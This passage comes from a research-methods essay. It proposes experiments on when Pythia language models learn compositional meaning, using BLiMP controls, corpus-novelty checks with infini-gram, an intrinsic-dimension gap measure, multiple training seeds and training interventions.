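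Early Pythia checkpoints are weak models, so word strings may matter even more for them. A researcher should train an n-gram model on the Pile, divide the BLiMP pairs into those it solves and those it doesn't, and use only the second group to estimate when learning occurs.

A single BLiMP average would also obscure the timing. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that collected English BLiMP scores from 25 papers, finds that finished models do very well but warns that composite scores can hide differences between phenomena. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that in small Pythia models, agreement between a noun and a pronoun's gender starts to develop early, between steps 100 and 1,000, at the same time as a sudden preference for male words. If "himself" were the right answer more often than "herself", that preference alone would raise the score, so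 each should be the right answer equally often.

### Testing a combination the model has never read

Even a perfect BLiMP score shows only that a model prefers grammatical sentences. To test whether the model combines meanings, the experimenter can describe an event and ask who did what. The model reads each sentence below, followed by the unfinished sentence "The person who received the praise was the".

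| First sentence | Correct next word |
|---|---|
| The baker praised the pilot. | pilot |
| The pilot praised the baker. | baker |
| The baker was praised by the pilot. | baker |
| The pilot was praised by the baker. | pilot |

For each version, the margin is log P(correct noun) − log P(other noun). Averaging the four margins cancels any fixed preference for one noun, because each noun is correct twice. It also cancels a preference for the last noun mentioned, which is correct in the first two versions and wrong in the other two. A model with only these preferences would average zero. The margin is more sensitive than counting right answers, which helps when a small model is only starting to learn the distinction.

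The noun–verb–noun combination must also be new to the model. Lee and colleagues couldn't check this for their sentences because they had no way to search the Pile. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that counts any sequence of tokens in large text collections, including the Pile's training portion.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used the public version of this index to find how often Pythia had encountered particular sentences. A query takes about 30 milliseconds, so 10,000 queries would take about five minutes. Two of his precautions apply here. First, a broken query returns nothing, just like a query for an absent sentence, so each batch should begin with a sentence known to be present, for which he used "It is a truth universally acknowledged". Second, the index counts only exact matches, so a query will miss a copy that has a different quotation mark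 or line break.

The researcher should search for the core of each test sentence, such as "baker praised the pilot", along with its passive form, other tenses and plurals. Searching only for the whole sentence would be too easy a check, since a long sentence can be new even if the model has read about bakers praising pilots. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that capitals and a leading space change the tokens and therefore the count. The researcher can also use the index to find passages that contain "baker", "praised" and "pilot" within 1,000 tokens of each other. Most of these will be irrelevant, but reading them would reveal any descriptions of the same event in different words.

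Even if the full combination "baker praised the pilot" never appears in the training data, its parts can still appear there. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) found that models complete a sequence of tokens with lower loss when it is more frequent in their training data. The researcher should therefore record how often "baker praised" and "praised the pilot" occur and balance these counts across the test.

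The researcher should also build every sentence from the same template, because creating new combinations by changing a word in a real sentence introduces a bias. Nik Khah compared sentences from novels with versions that had one word replaced by a near-synonym. The original had the lower loss in over 90% of pairs, by about 0.4 per token, and the difference was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. He attributes the difference to the author's choice of words.

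### Comparing the gaps

At each checkpoint, the experimenter measures the ID of four datasets and calculates the difference of gaps:

D = (free − coupled in normal order) − (free − coupled in scrambled order).

The words in each sentence are the same in both orders, so overlap alone would produce equal gaps and leave D at zero. A change that lowered all four IDs by the same amount would not affect D.

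The table shows an example with invented numbers.

| Step | Free, normal | Coupled, normal | Free, scrambled | Coupled, scrambled | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 18 |

At step 1,000, D has risen from 0 to 10 only because both scrambled IDs have halved. Free text still has twice the ID of coupled text in either order. By step 2,000, scrambled free text has only 1.2 times the ID of scrambled coupled text, so scrambling has also weakened the relative effect of free combination. Reporting the ratio of ratios (1, 1 and 1.67 in this example) alongside D would distinguish these cases. A claim that the model has started to treat the two orders differently is safest when both measures change.

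D doesn't cancel errors that grow with dimension. TwoNN underestimates high dimensions most, and the four datasets can have very different IDs. Computing D at several neighbourhood scales would show how much the result depends on the estimator, and computing it with RankMe would show whether the spread of variance changes in the same way. The experimenter should also choose the layers in advance, for instance by averaging over the middle third, because with dozens of layers, one is likely to change at any given time.

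### How many training runs, and how precise a date?

Lee and colleagues' five samples agree closely, which shows that 10,000 sentences are enough to measure a given model. This agreement does not show whether another model, trained from a different starting point, would change at the same stage of training. For questions about training, each run counts as one observation, however many sentences, layers or checkpoints it provides.

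PolyPythias makes such a test possible. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new versions of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which gives ten runs per size, including the original. Each run has the usual 154 checkpoints. The random seed sets the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches, while the Pile, the code and the other settings stay the same.

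Ten runs are enough for a simple test of order. If the two changes were equally likely to come first, the chance of the same one coming first in all ten runs would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. With three runs it would be 0.25. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss and unusually low final accuracy, so the experimenter should decide in advance how to treat them. If they were excluded, the chance for the other eight would still be only about 0.008.

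Comparing seeds can rule out a lucky starting point or an unusual stretch of text as the cause of the change near step 1,000, but not the learning-rate schedule, which is the same in every run. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech and sentence structure, and measured how much the probes changed from one checkpoint to the next. The probes changed most at around step 2,000, which they describe as the end of warm-up.

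That peak is weaker evidence for an effect of the schedule than it seems. The gap between Pythia's public checkpoints increases until step 2,000 and is constant afterwards. If the researchers compared every successive pair, each comparison up to that point covered more training steps than the one before, so the change in the probes could peak there even if the change per step was already falling.

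The experimenter could date a change in a measure by when it has completed half its total rise. The first detectable change is a poorer choice because ID has very little sampling error, so it would seem to change before a noisier test score even if both began to rise together.

The date can only be narrowed to an interval between checkpoints. If D and the score for new combinations both pass their halfway points in the same interval, we can't tell which did so first. More seeds won't show the order, because all the runs have the same checkpoints.

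More precise dating requires a new training run that saves checkpoints more often, such as every 25 steps from step 500 to step 2,500. The run could stop at step 5,000, which is 3.5% of the normal 143,000 steps, as long as its learning rate follows the schedule for the full run.

### Does geometry predict later scores?

A correlation between two measures that both rise during training proves little. A better test is whether D helps to predict the next score for new combinations when the researcher already knows the current score, the loss and the training step:

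next score = *a* + *b* × current score + *c* × loss + *d* × D + error.

The constant *a* takes a separate value at each checkpoint, so it absorbs anything all runs share at that step. The coefficient *d* then shows whether a run with a higher D than the others later scores better. The researcher should fit the equation to nine runs, predict the tenth, and repeat this for each run, with and without D. The equation should also include agreement with an n-gram model as a predictor, since word statistics are the main rival explanation.

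Such a test can easily fail. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used regressions across 32 models and found that syntax probes didn't explain accuracy on BLiMP. The runs here may also be too similar. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that early changes may happen so consistently across seeds that they reveal little about which ones are connected, and they suggest interventions instead.

### Changing what the model learns from

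The most direct intervention is to train models on text that differs in how freely words combine. A researcher could select 50 adjectives and 50 nouns and edit a corpus so that each adjective occurs with 45 of the nouns in one version and with only five in the other. Each word would be equally frequent in both versions, and the researcher would test the models on adjective-noun pairs that appear in neither.

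If D marks compositional learning, it should rise later, or less, in the models trained on the restricted text, and their scores on the missing pairs should lag in the same way. A delay in D alone wouldn't be conclusive, because the restricted text also has more repetitive word pairs. It would be more informative if D rose at the usual time in models that never learn to handle the missing pairs, which would count strongly against claim (c).

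*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) is a precedent for this kind of training. It trained two kinds of model on English and Japanese text with altered word order and tracked their grammar scores over 12 passes through the data. The models trained on natural word order scored significantly higher in six of ten comparisons.

Runs should be the unit of analysis because scores from the same run aren't independent. Each comparison used 864 pairs of scores, from two kinds of model, three seeds, 12 passes and 12 categories of grammar, but only six pairs of trained models produced them. The tests therefore overstate the certainty of the small differences, though these may be real.

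Altered word order would also provide a control for D. Suppose a model is trained only on English with the verb at the end of each clause, as in "the baker the pilot praised." If D reflects what a model has learned, it should be positive for this model when verb-final order is counted as normal and ordinary English as scrambled. If ordinary English still had the larger gap, the cause would have to be something about the sentences or the architecture.

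A second intervention changes the length of warm-up, for example to half or four times the original. Longer warm-up will probably slow all learning at first, so a later rise in D wouldn't by itself show that the schedule causes the rise. The researcher should therefore compare the loss at which D rises in each version. If the loss is the same in every version, the rise follows the model's progress in learning. If D rises at the end of warm-up whatever the loss, the schedule is the better explanation.

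The researcher could also add a term to the loss that discourages or encourages the change in D, much as Chen and colleagues suppressed and promoted syntactic attention in BERT. TwoNN may be too noisy on small batches, so the researcher might have to replace ID with a smoother measure such as the participation ratio. If models learned new combinations as early as usual without the change in D, the change would be at most a by-product. If suppressing the change delayed the learning of new combinations but not of common word pairs, that would be evidence of a specific link between geometry and compositional learning. If it harmed both, that would suggest only that the extra term had disrupted training.

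### What each explanation predicts

A researcher could begin with public checkpoints. Ten runs of one model size, with 13 checkpoints each from step 128 to step 10,000, would give 520 measurements of ID across four datasets. Lee and colleagues needed about half an hour for each model and dataset, so this would take about 260 hours of computing, which could be split across machines. The interventions require new training, but models with 14 million or 70 million parameters would be enough for a first test.

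| Test | Compositional learning | Surface statistics | Training schedule | Public checkpoints enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple distant words instead of neighbours | D still rises | D stays near zero if shared word strings caused it | No specific prediction | Yes |
| Rearrange blocks of four words | Large effect on ID | About a fifth of the effect of a full scramble if broken pairs caused it | No specific prediction | Yes |
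| Test new combinations | Scores rise close to the change in D in every run | Scores rise much later or not at all | Scores and D may rise together because both follow the learning rate | Yes, within the checkpoint spacing |
| Predict later scores in an unseen run | D helps after accounting for loss, step and n-gram agreement | D adds nothing beyond n-gram agreement | D adds nothing beyond step | Yes, if the runs differ enough |
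| Train on restricted combinations | D and scores are both delayed or reduced | D can rise in models that fail on new pairs | D rises at the usual step | No |
| Change the length of warm-up | D rises at about the same loss | D rises at about the same loss | D rises at the end of warm-up | No |
| Suppress the change in D | New combinations suffer more than common word pairs | Word pairs suffer at least as much, or neither suffers | No specific effect on new combinations | No |
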